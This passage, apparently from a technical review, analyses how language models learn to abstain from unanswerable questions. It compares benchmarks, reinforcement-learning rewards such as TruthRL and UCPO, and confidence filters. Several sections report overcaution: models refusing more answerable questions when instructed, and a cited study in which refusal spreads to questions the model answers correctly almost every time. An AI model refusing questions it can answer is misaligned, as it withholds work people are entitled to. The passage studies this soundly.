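With the instruction, most of these models declined a larger share of both unanswerable questions (up 14 to 23 percentage points) and answerable ones (up 3 to 9 points). Precision only partly reflects the added refusals of answerable questions. For the trained 4B model, it fell only from 91.2% to 84.7%, while those refusals nearly tripled. Some of them may have been sensible, since the model might have answered incorrectly, which the benchmark doesn't check.

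The instruction to abstain raised the 14B model's recall by 20.8 points before training but only 4.7 points after. The smaller models kept most of their response to the instruction, but a developer still can't assume that a prompt written for one version of a model will work as well on the next.

Kirichenko and colleagues consider the system prompt useful in practice but think it doesn't resolve the models' "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". The results only partly support this. A model that could not recognise a defective question would abstain more on every kind of question when told to, much as Mistral 7B did when Madhusudhan and colleagues warned it about wrong answers. The extra abstentions by Li and colleagues' models were mostly on questions they should have declined, so the models could already recognise many defective questions and didn't act on this until prompted.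 But even with the instruction, the best model in the table answered more than a third of the questions it should have declined.

### The same benchmark on newer models

The 20 models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025 or before. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial models from late 2025 on six of AbstentionBench's question sets to compare them with a small model they had trained to abstain. The table gives the commercial models' recall in percent.

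| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answers | 100.0 | 95.7 | 82.6 |
| Ambiguous questions about stereotypes | 100.0 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Controversial questions | 85.7 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics problems, some with facts missing | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| Questions with false premises | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| Facts that change over time | 73.2 | 35.7 | 19.6 |

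All three models did well when the topic alone showed that a question couldn't be answered. But they answered about a third of the mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact, and between a third and nearly half of the questions with false premises. None of them declined a mathematics problem that included all the necessary facts.

Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low recall on changing facts to overconfidence, but the benchmark's labels may be out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the answers recorded in October and December 2024 and marked a question for abstention if its answer had changed. They chose the second date to be later than the training data of every model they tested. A model trained on text from 2025 could know the newer answer and be right to give it. Gemini 3 had the lowest recall on this set and the highest accuracy on its stable questions (81.8%),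 which is as consistent with more recent knowledge as with overconfidence.

The percentages are also consistent with samples of about 100 questions or fewer per set, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Pan and colleagues don't report the prompt they gave the commercial models, so their figures are hard to compare with the original ones.

### Factual questions with an answer

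Two other tests use questions that do have answers, so abstention depends on what the model knows. SimpleQA, from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), consists of short factual questions, and a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the first results, o1-mini and o1-preview declined more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models may use their extra thinking to recognise when they don't know something.

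This is the opposite of the pattern in AbstentionBench, but both results can be true. Thinking for longer may help a model notice that it can't recall a fact, but may also encourage it to invent a missing number in a mathematics problem. The models also come from different developers, who trained them differently.

OpenAI's post on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a more recent comparison from the GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance document published with the model. All figures are percentages, and coverage and risk are calculated from the first three rows.

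| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Coverage | 48 | 99 |
| Risk | 54 | 76 |

Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are small reasoning models. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave 2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and 49 fewer wrong ones. If it would otherwise have guessed as o4-mini did, abstaining removed about 65% of its wrong answers and 8% of its correct ones. That would be a discrimination of 0.57, higher than any result with Zong and colleagues' prompt. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI didn't ask the model for its best guesses on the questions it declined. More than half of the answers that gpt-5-thinking-mini did give were still wrong.

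The comparison doesn't test o4-mini with a confidence filter. To match gpt-5-thinking-mini, the filter would have to release 48 answers per 100 questions and include 22 of o4-mini's 24 correct ones. That would require very good confidence scores, but without the test we can't say how much gpt-5-thinking-mini improves on a filtered o4-mini. The figures also don't isolate the effect of training, because gpt-5-thinking-mini is a different model with a different training history, and the table doesn't show what either model was told about abstaining.

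### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial and open models, maintains a larger factual test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A language model generated its 6,000 questions, which cover six subject areas, from academic and industry sources. The test's main score, the index, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, scaled to run from −100 to 100. TruthRL uses the same payoffs, under which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 0.5.

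The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is calculated differently from the one defined earlier. It covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

The formula gives hallucination rates of 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini on the SimpleQA results above. Their index scores would be −4 and −51. A system that declined every question would score 0 on both measures, which is the best possible hallucination rate and a higher index score than either model's.

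When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0 on the index, so they did little better than a system that never answered. Anthropic's models led because they had low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models placed well because they gave more correct answers.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting as the most accurate model, with correct answers to 57% of questions. Its index would have been 14 even if it had answered all the remaining questions wrongly. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

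By June, Artificial Analysis had tested MiniCPM5-1B, a very small open model, and measured a hallucination rate of 1%. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably reached 1% by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer, and perhaps many that it could. The rate doesn't measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered, because it counts every declined question as one the model didn't know.

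### Separating the prompt from the training

A released model's score depends on its weights, any standing instructions from the developer, the tester's prompt and the reasoning setting. The prompt's wording alone can have a large effect. GPT-5 mini, for example, answered far more questions when it was asked for a confidence figure. Two rankings of the same models could therefore differ because the testers phrased one sentence differently.

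A high abstention rate could come from a cautious model or from a prompt that asked for caution, and a scoring rule doesn't separate the two. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page describes a test that penalizes bad guesses, but the penalty can change a model's answers during the test only if the prompt mentions it or invites abstention. SimpleQA likewise lets the grader mark an answer "not attempted" without telling the model that this grade exists.

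Testing two products on the same questions with the same prompt shows which one guesses less under those conditions, which is useful to someone choosing between them. It doesn't establish that the more cautious product is better at telling which questions it can answer correctly, because the two answer different shares of the questions. It also doesn't show that training produced the difference.

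To isolate the effect of the prompt, researchers have to hold the weights fixed and change the instruction, as Kirichenko and colleagues and Li and colleagues did. Isolating the effect of training requires giving the same prompt to versions of one model from before and after a training stage, as in the Tülu and Qwen3 comparisons. Outsiders can run the first experiment on a commercial model such as GPT-5.5, at least for the part of the prompt they control, but they can run the second only if the developer also releases the earlier versions.

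## Abstention learned by reinforcement against a confidence filter

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a confidence filter on the original model would do as well as training the model to abstain, which a comparison of the model before and after training can't show. They trained three open models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B) with each of three methods, R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, and compared the results with filters at matched coverage. The models answered from memory, on questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Each combination of model and question set had its own training run, giving nine test cases per method.

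### How the three methods work

R-Tuning (Hanning Zhang and others, 2024) is a form of supervised fine-tuning that attaches a statement of certainty to each answer. The researchers first test the model on the training questions. They then fine-tune it on the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. For example, a model that had said Niels Gade was born in Leipzig would train on "Copenhagen" and "I am unsure". At test time, the researchers count an answer marked unsure as an abstention. Other groups use the name R-Tuning for a simpler method that trains the model to respond "I don't know" to questions it can't answer.

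Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, apply their rewards of +1, 0 and −1 through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several replies to the same question, and each reply gets an advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from it:

advantage = (the reply's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

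Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and the model writes five replies. If one is "I don't know" and four are wrong, the average reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the abstention has an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. If the other four replies are right, the average is 0.8 and the abstention has an advantage of −2. The update makes "I don't know" more likely on questions the model can't answer and less likely on those it can. In a mixed group, abstention becomes more likely if wrong answers outnumber right ones, which agrees with the confidence threshold of 0.5 implied by these rewards.

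Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UCPO* that a fixed reward for abstaining goes wrong with both strong and weak models. They give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a value r in between for abstaining. With these payoffs r is the confidence threshold, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds r. They show that an abstention's advantage turns negative once the share of correct answers among those given exceeds r. They call this a bias that makes capable models overconfident, but the reward should have this effect. Their objection about weak models is stronger, because if a model almost never gets a question right, the push towards abstaining outweighs the push towards the rare correct answer, and the model may learn to refuse instead of learning to solve the problem.

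UCPO calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers among themselves, leaving out the abstentions. An abstention's advantage is then the right answers' advantage multiplied by

[W / (U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R / (R + W)] × U,

where R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the multiplier is about 0.21, so the update mildly encourages abstaining. With four right, one wrong and three abstentions it is about −0.14, and the update discourages it. The incentive therefore depends on how often the model already abstains as well as on how often it is right.

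UCPO also discards every group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. A question the model always gets wrong therefore gives it no signal to abstain, although abstention would be most useful there.

### What TruthRL gained in its authors' tests

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying documents. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions when it has the documents. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

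| Method | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 48.8 | 43.5 | 92.3 | 47.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 100 | 49.3 |
| R-Tuning with "I don't know" as the target | 48.4 | 33.1 | 81.5 | 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 or −1 only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 99.8 | 39.6 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 76.0 | 25.5 |

With the documents, TruthRL gave less than half as many wrong answers as the prompted model and raised right answers by almost eight percentage points. Without them, it gave nearly as many right answers as the prompted model (38.7% against 40.1%) and far fewer wrong ones (16.3% against 44.5%). In the same setting, R-Tuning lowered right answers by 14 points and wrong answers by only 5.

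Larger models also improved, but by less. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, TruthRL lowered wrong answers from 26.4% to 17.3% and left right answers almost unchanged at about 58%. The method also depends on a good grader. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based checker instead of a language model to grade replies during training, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right.

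These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from abstaining well, because TruthRL answered 76% of the questions and the prompted model 92%, and Wei and colleagues did not test a confidence filter. On CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, TruthRL raised abstentions only from 10.7% to 14.6%, while correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, so most of the improvement on those questions came from answering better.

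### Answering better and declining better

Zhang and colleagues separate the effect of declining questions from the effect of changing answers. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the model declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong. If it kept its old answers to the other 70, it would make 16 errors, a risk of 22.9%. But training also corrects some of those answers and makes others wrong, for a net gain of five correct answers. This leaves 11 errors, a risk of 15.7%.

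Zhang and colleagues call the net corrections as a share of the answers given answering ability, here 5/70 or 7.1%. Distinguishing ability is the share of the declined questions that the original model had got wrong, here 24/30 or 80%. Risk then follows exactly:

risk = starting risk / coverage − answering ability − [(1 − coverage) / coverage] × distinguishing ability.

For the example this gives 0.571 − 0.071 − 0.343 = 0.157.

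Distinguishing ability differs from the discrimination that Zong and colleagues measure. In the example, the model withholds 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers, so its discrimination is 0.5. A system that declined questions at random would have a discrimination of 0, but its distinguishing ability would equal the starting risk, which is 40% here. Distinguishing ability is therefore useful only for comparing methods that start from the same model and answer the same share of questions.

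It also relies on the original model's answers, because TruthRL gives no answer when it abstains. So if the model learned a fact during training but still declines the question, the abstention counts as good.

### TruthRL's advantage over a filter

The next table compares TruthRL with two filters applied to the original model and matched to TruthRL's coverage. The starting risk is calculated from the published figures and equals the distinguishing ability of random abstention. All figures are percentages.

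| Model and questions | Coverage | Starting risk | TruthRL, answering | TruthRL, distinguishing | Token probability, distinguishing | Semantic entropy, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 50.6 | 66.9 | 6.5 | 87.4 | 67.9 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 19.7 | 80.5 | 5.3 | 91.8 | 78.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 72.7 | 39.8 | 6.1 | 86.2 | 43.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 50.5 | 63.3 | 4.7 | 84.9 | 65.3 | 85.6 |
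| Qwen3, PopQA | 20.1 | 77.7 | 1.2 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 78.1 | 32.9 | 3.3 | 83.7 | 39.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 77.5 | 48.8 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 77.3 |
| Llama, PopQA | 43.4 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 86.9 | 69.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 90.1 | 19.3 | 2.8 | 70.7 | 34.5 | 72.0 |

On average, TruthRL has a distinguishing ability of 84.29% and the semantic-entropy filter 84.64%. Their scores differ by no more than 1.4 points in any of the nine cases, and the filter scores higher in six. Abstentions learned by reinforcement on up to 10,000 questions were therefore about as accurate as those made by withholding the answers on which the original model's samples disagreed most.

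The token-probability filter averages only 59.47%, while random abstention would average about 55%. This is probably because these models reason before they answer. Once an answer appears in the reasoning, the model repeats it with high probability whether or not it is right. Comparing TruthRL with this filter alone would have made TruthRL look much better at deciding when to abstain.

TruthRL still had lower average risk than the semantic-entropy filter, 26.93% against 31.29%, because it was correct on a net 5.07% more of the questions it answered. The result counts against the idea that abstention training gives a model new self-knowledge, because the original model's outputs already carried a signal of about the same quality.

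Semantic entropy takes more compute to run than TruthRL because it needs extra samples, but a probe doesn't need them. At TruthRL's coverage, a probe filter on the original model had an average risk of 31.46%, almost the same as semantic entropy's.

### Accuracy training followed by a filter

If TruthRL leads because it answers better, adding a filter to an equally well-trained model should close the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions with GRPO, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer. They then applied a confidence filter to the trained models, a method they call Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS).

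The table gives average risk over the nine cases, in percent, at each trained method's own coverage.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, original model | Probe, original model | Semantic entropy, after accuracy training | Probe, after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.33 | 30.97 | 31.18 | 26.97 | 25.88 |
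| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.08 | 31.40 | 31.46 | 27.46 | 25.95 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

A semantic-entropy filter on the original model, with no further training, had lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine cases and lower risk than UCPO in eight.

R-Tuning's weakness may come from its training targets, which include correct answers to questions the model got wrong. Wei and colleagues found that plain supervised fine-tuning on correct answers lowered Llama's accuracy on CRAG without documents from 40.1% to 28.9%. Training on unfamiliar facts can therefore damage abilities a model already has.

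The two Qwen models get more questions wrong on PopQA than on Natural Questions, yet after UCPO they answered 36.7% and 41.2% of PopQA and only 14.7% and 17.4% of Natural Questions. This would be expected if the model learns nothing from groups of sampled replies that contain no right answer, which are common on PopQA. The test may also have put UCPO at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues sampled five replies per question while Zeng and colleagues sampled eight, and smaller groups more often lack a right or a wrong answer.

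Zeng and colleagues' own results are better, but the models they compare differ in coverage. On multiple-choice questions from GPQA and a cleaned-up version of MMLU, Llama's average risk was 54.4% with a prompt and 41.4% after UCPO training. The prompted model answered about 97% of the questions and the trained one about 53%.

TruthRL is the strongest competitor to TAPS. TAPS, using accuracy training with a probe, had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.49 points lower on average across all 27. On Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model, TAPS had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by 5.05 points on average. On the two non-reasoning models, it had lower risk in only 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, its average risk on those two models was 0.94 points higher than TruthRL's. TruthRL had improved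 Qwen3's answers less than the other models', which left more room for accuracy training to do better.

The two approaches seem to perform about equally on the non-reasoning models, since grading error alone could produce differences of this size. The filter is clearly ahead on Qwen3, with a gap of 6 to 10 points on PopQA. One reasoning model is too little evidence that a filter works better for reasoning models in general, although Zhang and colleagues consider the result promising for them.

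### What accuracy training does to confidence

Training that rewards only correct answers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine cases, but it often made the model's own confidence less informative. The decline was largest for Llama, whose token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy all became noticeably worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. At R-Tuning's coverage on TriviaQA, the semantic-entropy filter had a risk of 7.14% before accuracy training and 9.66% after it, so training made the filtered system worse even though it made the model more accurate.

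The probe did better, with its risk on the same questions falling from 8.15% to 5.95%. Refitting it after training lets it adapt to changes in the hidden states. Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of the 90 comparisons between a filter on the original model and the same filter on the trained model, by 3.55 points on average. It lowered risk in every comparison that used a probe.

A model can therefore lose some of its ability to express doubt while its hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones. This resembles the loss of abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models, but here a small classifier recovers most of the information lost from the model's answers.

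A company that runs its own models can fit such a probe, but a customer who sees only text has to sample several answers instead. Accuracy training weakened this kind of sampling-based signal in Llama.

Zhang and colleagues also put a filter on TruthRL itself, using Qwen3 and a probe fitted to the questions TruthRL chose to answer. This performed about the same as TAPS on TriviaQA. On the other two datasets, it was sometimes better at low coverage and worse near TruthRL's own coverage. Such a filter can only lower TruthRL's coverage.

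### Why trained models settle at one coverage

In TruthRL, the reward for abstaining is the closest equivalent to a filter's adjustable cut-off. Raising this reward from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 and should make the model abstain much more often.

Changing the abstention reward had little effect on the trained models. Across rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine cases. Qwen2.5 answered 51.7%, 50.6% and 47.0% of Natural Questions. On PopQA, its coverage rose instead of falling, from 19.5% to 19.7% to 23.2%.

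In a separate test on Qwen2.5, Zhang and colleagues first set the reward for abstaining to −1, the same as for an error, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped abruptly, although the threshold had risen only from 0 to 0.05. Raising the reward further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, changed coverage little and not always in the expected direction.

The formula for the advantage suggests one reason. If the reward for abstaining is −0.9 in the earlier group of one abstention and four wrong answers, the average is −0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04. The abstention's advantage is then 0.08/0.04 = 2, the same as when the reward was 0. When a group contains only two kinds of reply, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how far apart their rewards are. At −1, abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the advantage falls to zero, which accounts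 for the jump. The exact reward matters only when the model gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions to the same question. With five replies per question, and many questions that a model always or never gets right, such groups may be too rare to determine its coverage.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a different account, based on how quickly training can change the probability p that a model answers a question. The gradient of the expected reward, which determines how training adjusts the model, contains the factor p × (1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. A model that has come to refuse almost every time rarely samples an answer, so it has almost no chance to learn that answering would be rewarded.

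Developers usually expect the training objective's penalty for drifting away from the original model to prevent this. Che and colleagues prove that the usual penalty contains the same factor, so the pull back towards the original model fades along with the reward signal. Training can still look healthy, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops making mistakes.

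Their proof needs three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- Abstaining must be an action the model chooses during training.
- The questions must share the internal signal that controls answering, so that pressure from hard questions also lowers the answer rate on easy ones.

The researchers tested the account on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, forcing the model's first token to be either "answer" or "refuse". On 500 questions the model could nearly always answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000, which indicates that refusal had spread from the hard questions to the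 easy ones.

In a single run with the 7B model, the probability of answering collapsed just as fast, stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end the median was back at 1.0, though the mean was only 0.65.

Zhang and colleagues cite this work to explain why TruthRL's coverage doesn't respond to the reward, but it fits only in part. Che and colleagues describe a collapse towards refusing everything, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models settled at coverages between 19% and 92%. With payoffs of +1 and −1, answering everything loses points whenever the starting risk is above 50%, which holds in five of the nine cases in the table of distinguishing ability. TruthRL still answered between 20% and 51% of the questions in those cases. Che and colleagues see no conflict with TruthRL's success. They note that some of the distortions they describe disappear at a penalty of one,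 and they did not test refusals that a model words freely. The fading signal on single questions may still apply to TruthRL. Once a model always answers one question and always declines another, changing the reward has little effect.

Their remedy resembles TAPS. The model must answer every question in training and attach a confidence, and the operator applies a threshold afterwards. They reward the confidence with the Brier score, but show that this alone would reward a model for becoming less accurate. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% scores 0.91. Adding a reward of more than one point for each correct answer removes this incentive. In three runs with the 1.5B model, this training raised coverage from 47% to 78–81% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A small classifier on the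 hidden state produced the confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

### Evidence that the reward does control caution

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, reach the opposite conclusion about the reward and call it a "direct control knob". They trained two small models with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model abstained. The last column is for a model that first had supervised fine-tuning, with "I don't know" as the target for the questions it had got wrong.

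| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B | Granite 3.3 2B, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78 | 16 | 7 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 100 | 41 | not tested |

The two models without the extra step abstained more with every increase in the reward. Granite gets about 47% of the questions right, so if it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it should answer everything at thresholds below 0.47 and nothing above that. It came close to this, abstaining on 7% of questions at a threshold of 0.375, 78% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.65.

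Qwen3 responded more gradually and showed some discrimination. With a reward of +0.3, its wrong answers fell from 27.3% of questions to 10.3%, and its right answers from 65.4% to 48.0%. These drops amount to 62% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. If the original model's answers show what the trained model would have said had it not abstained, its discrimination is about 0.36. Jha and colleagues did not compare either model with a filter.

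The fine-tuned Granite abstained on 4% to 8% of questions whatever the reward, including 5% at a reward of +0.1, so changing the reward had little effect there. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers, the same fine-tuning made the model very sensitive to the reward, and its abstention rate rose from 5.4% at −0.95 to 44.4% at −0.5 and 96.1% at 0. Without the fine-tuning, the model never abstained on MATH after reinforcement learning. The original model had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward.

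Wei and colleagues also found that the reward gave some control over abstention. On CRAG with documents, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 produced abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why the reward works in some and not others. Multiple-choice questions may help, because lucky guesses put right answers into more groups, and the size of the reward matters only in groups that contain all three kinds of reply. Jha and colleagues also tested on only about 100 questions, so a difference between 4% and 8% is a few answers, although a rise from 0% to 100% can't be chance.

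Zeng and colleagues trained models with fixed rewards for abstaining. Qwen3-8B abstained on almost none of its mathematics training problems. Llama, which got about 81% of the mathematics test problems wrong, came to abstain on nearly all of its training problems once the reward reached the equivalent of TruthRL's 0. Abstaining on nearly everything is a sensible response to that reward for a model that is so often wrong and can't tell which of its answers are right, but it leaves the model no chance to learn to solve the problems.

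Even when the reward controls how cautious the model is, each new level of caution requires another training run, and the developer doesn't learn the resulting coverage until the run finishes. Some researchers instead train one model to follow a threshold stated in its prompt, which would let the operator change coverage after training, as with a filter.

### Limits of the comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. They list larger models, questions with retrieved documents, and tasks in which a model acts over many steps as cases still to be studied. Long answers would be harder for a filter because it scores the whole reply, while a trained model could decline one part of a question and answer the rest.

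They also trained and tested every model on questions from the same set. The accuracy gains that make TAPS competitive come from this training, and the probe learns from the same kind of question that it later judges. A deployed assistant gets many kinds of questions, and on unfamiliar ones the gains could shrink and the probe could become less reliable. The same problem applies to TruthRL and the other trained methods, so the design doesn't obviously favour either side, but it can't show which would hold up better.

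Zhang and colleagues scored only the questions on which every method gave a usable output, leaving out those where a reply had a broken format or repeated endlessly. The original models produced most of these failures. Counting them as errors would have made the filters on the original models look worse and accuracy training look better, so the researchers left them out to test their own method more strictly. A user of the original models would therefore see more failures than the published risks suggest.

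## Training a model to follow a stated confidence threshold

Researchers can train one model to adjust its caution to the prompt by including a confidence threshold in the training prompts and varying it. The model should then answer readily at a threshold of 0.1 and abstain more at 0.9. Cheng and colleagues trained an early version, a Llama 2 model with a confidence level in its instruction, but the levels were not probabilities of being right.

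Models without this training barely respond to the size of stated payoffs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B did use a stated threshold, but it underweighted its own confidence. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

### Four training recipes

Terven and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a threshold t in each prompt. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned nothing. They trained at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested at 0.65 and 0.85, so learning a separate behavior for each training threshold would not cover the test thresholds.

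The experiment compared four training recipes, called arms. In all four, the model sees each question three times and writes eight replies each time. The training algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies in its group.

| Arm | Replies compared | Thresholds per question | Threshold used in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two groups of four | one, repeated | the stated one |
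| B | one group of eight | one, repeated | the stated one |
| C | one group of eight | all three | the stated one |
| D | one group of eight | all three | always 0.75 |

Comparing B with A isolates the effect of group size. Comparing C with B tests whether training on the same question at several thresholds helps, although the mix of thresholds within each update also changes. Arm D uses the same prompts as C, but its reward ignores the stated threshold, so if C outperformed D, it would mean that the reward has to depend on the threshold.

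The next table gives results averaged over the two test thresholds and, for trained systems, over three training runs with different random seeds. The score is the average number of points per question under the rule above. Coverage and risk are percentages.

| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
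| Untrained, threshold in prompt | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.141 | 57.1 | 74.1 | −0.279 |
| Arm A | 27.5 | 28.7 | −0.009 | 12.8 | 55.6 | −0.038 |
| Arm B | 31.0 | 25.7 | −0.001 | 12.5 | 54.1 | −0.036 |
| Arm C | 27.6 | 22.1 | 0.009 | 10.0 | 48.5 | −0.023 |
| Arm D | 46.3 | 31.0 | −0.027 | 23.4 | 58.5 | −0.077 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2 | 23.0 | 0.024 | 10.7 | 63.6 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 0.042 | 9.5 | 43.0 | −0.012 |
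| Never answering | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

All four arms made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did. The differences between the arms are unreliable. On TriviaQA, B beat A by 0.008 points on average, C beat B by 0.010 and C beat D by 0.036, but each difference reversed in one of the three seeds, and all three 99% intervals include zero. Only arm C scored higher than never answering would, but it scored below the calibrated filter, which did not require training the model.

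The trained models also barely followed the threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA fell by 2.03 percentage points in arm C and by 2.23 in arm D, whose reward never changed. On a smaller set of 200 TriviaQA questions, arm C answered 29.8% at a threshold of 0.60 and 24.5% at 0.95.

Terven and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the reward arithmetic. If all eight replies are answers, four right and four wrong, each right answer scores 4/7 above the average of the others at any threshold, because changing the threshold moves every reward by the same amount. The threshold matters only if some replies abstain. With four right answers, three wrong ones and one "I don't know", the abstention scores 0.03 above the average of the others at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.33 above it at 0.9. The untrained model abstained on only about a fifth of the TriviaQA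 questions, so groups without an abstention were probably common early in training.

The training budget was also very small. A timing check led the researchers to halve the planned training set to 504 questions, which gave 12,096 replies per run. The recorded experiments took 35.4 hours in total on one machine with a single NVIDIA GB10 chip, including 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. The result is inconclusive about reinforcement learning in general, and Terven and colleagues present it that way.

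### A separate judge of the model's answers

In the same study, the researchers trained a selector without changing the answering model, Qwen3-14B. The model wrote four candidate answers to each of 2,000 training questions. The researchers then trained a second set of added weights for the model to judge, from the question and the candidate, whether each of the 8,000 answers was correct. At test time, the selector produces a P(True) score, and a rule releases the answer if the calibrated score exceeds the threshold. The comparison filter uses P(True) from the original model. Both judge identical answers, so any difference between them comes from which answers they release.

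Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised TriviaQA coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly all of the gain in coverage came from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 20.9% with a risk of 11.3%. At 0.65, the two systems released nearly the same share of answers, about 41% for the selector and 40.2% for the filter, but the selector's risk was 16.2% against the filter's 23.0%. This comparison at nearly matched coverage is the best evidence that the selector is better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

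The selector's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the original score. Extra labels alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers refit the original score with a logistic regression on the same 8,000 labeled answers, the result was practically identical to the calibrated filter, since recalibration leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The selector could use the text of the question and answer. It may have drawn on knowledge in Qwen3-14B that the plain True-or-False question didn't bring out, or it may have learned which kinds of trivia question the model tends to get wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

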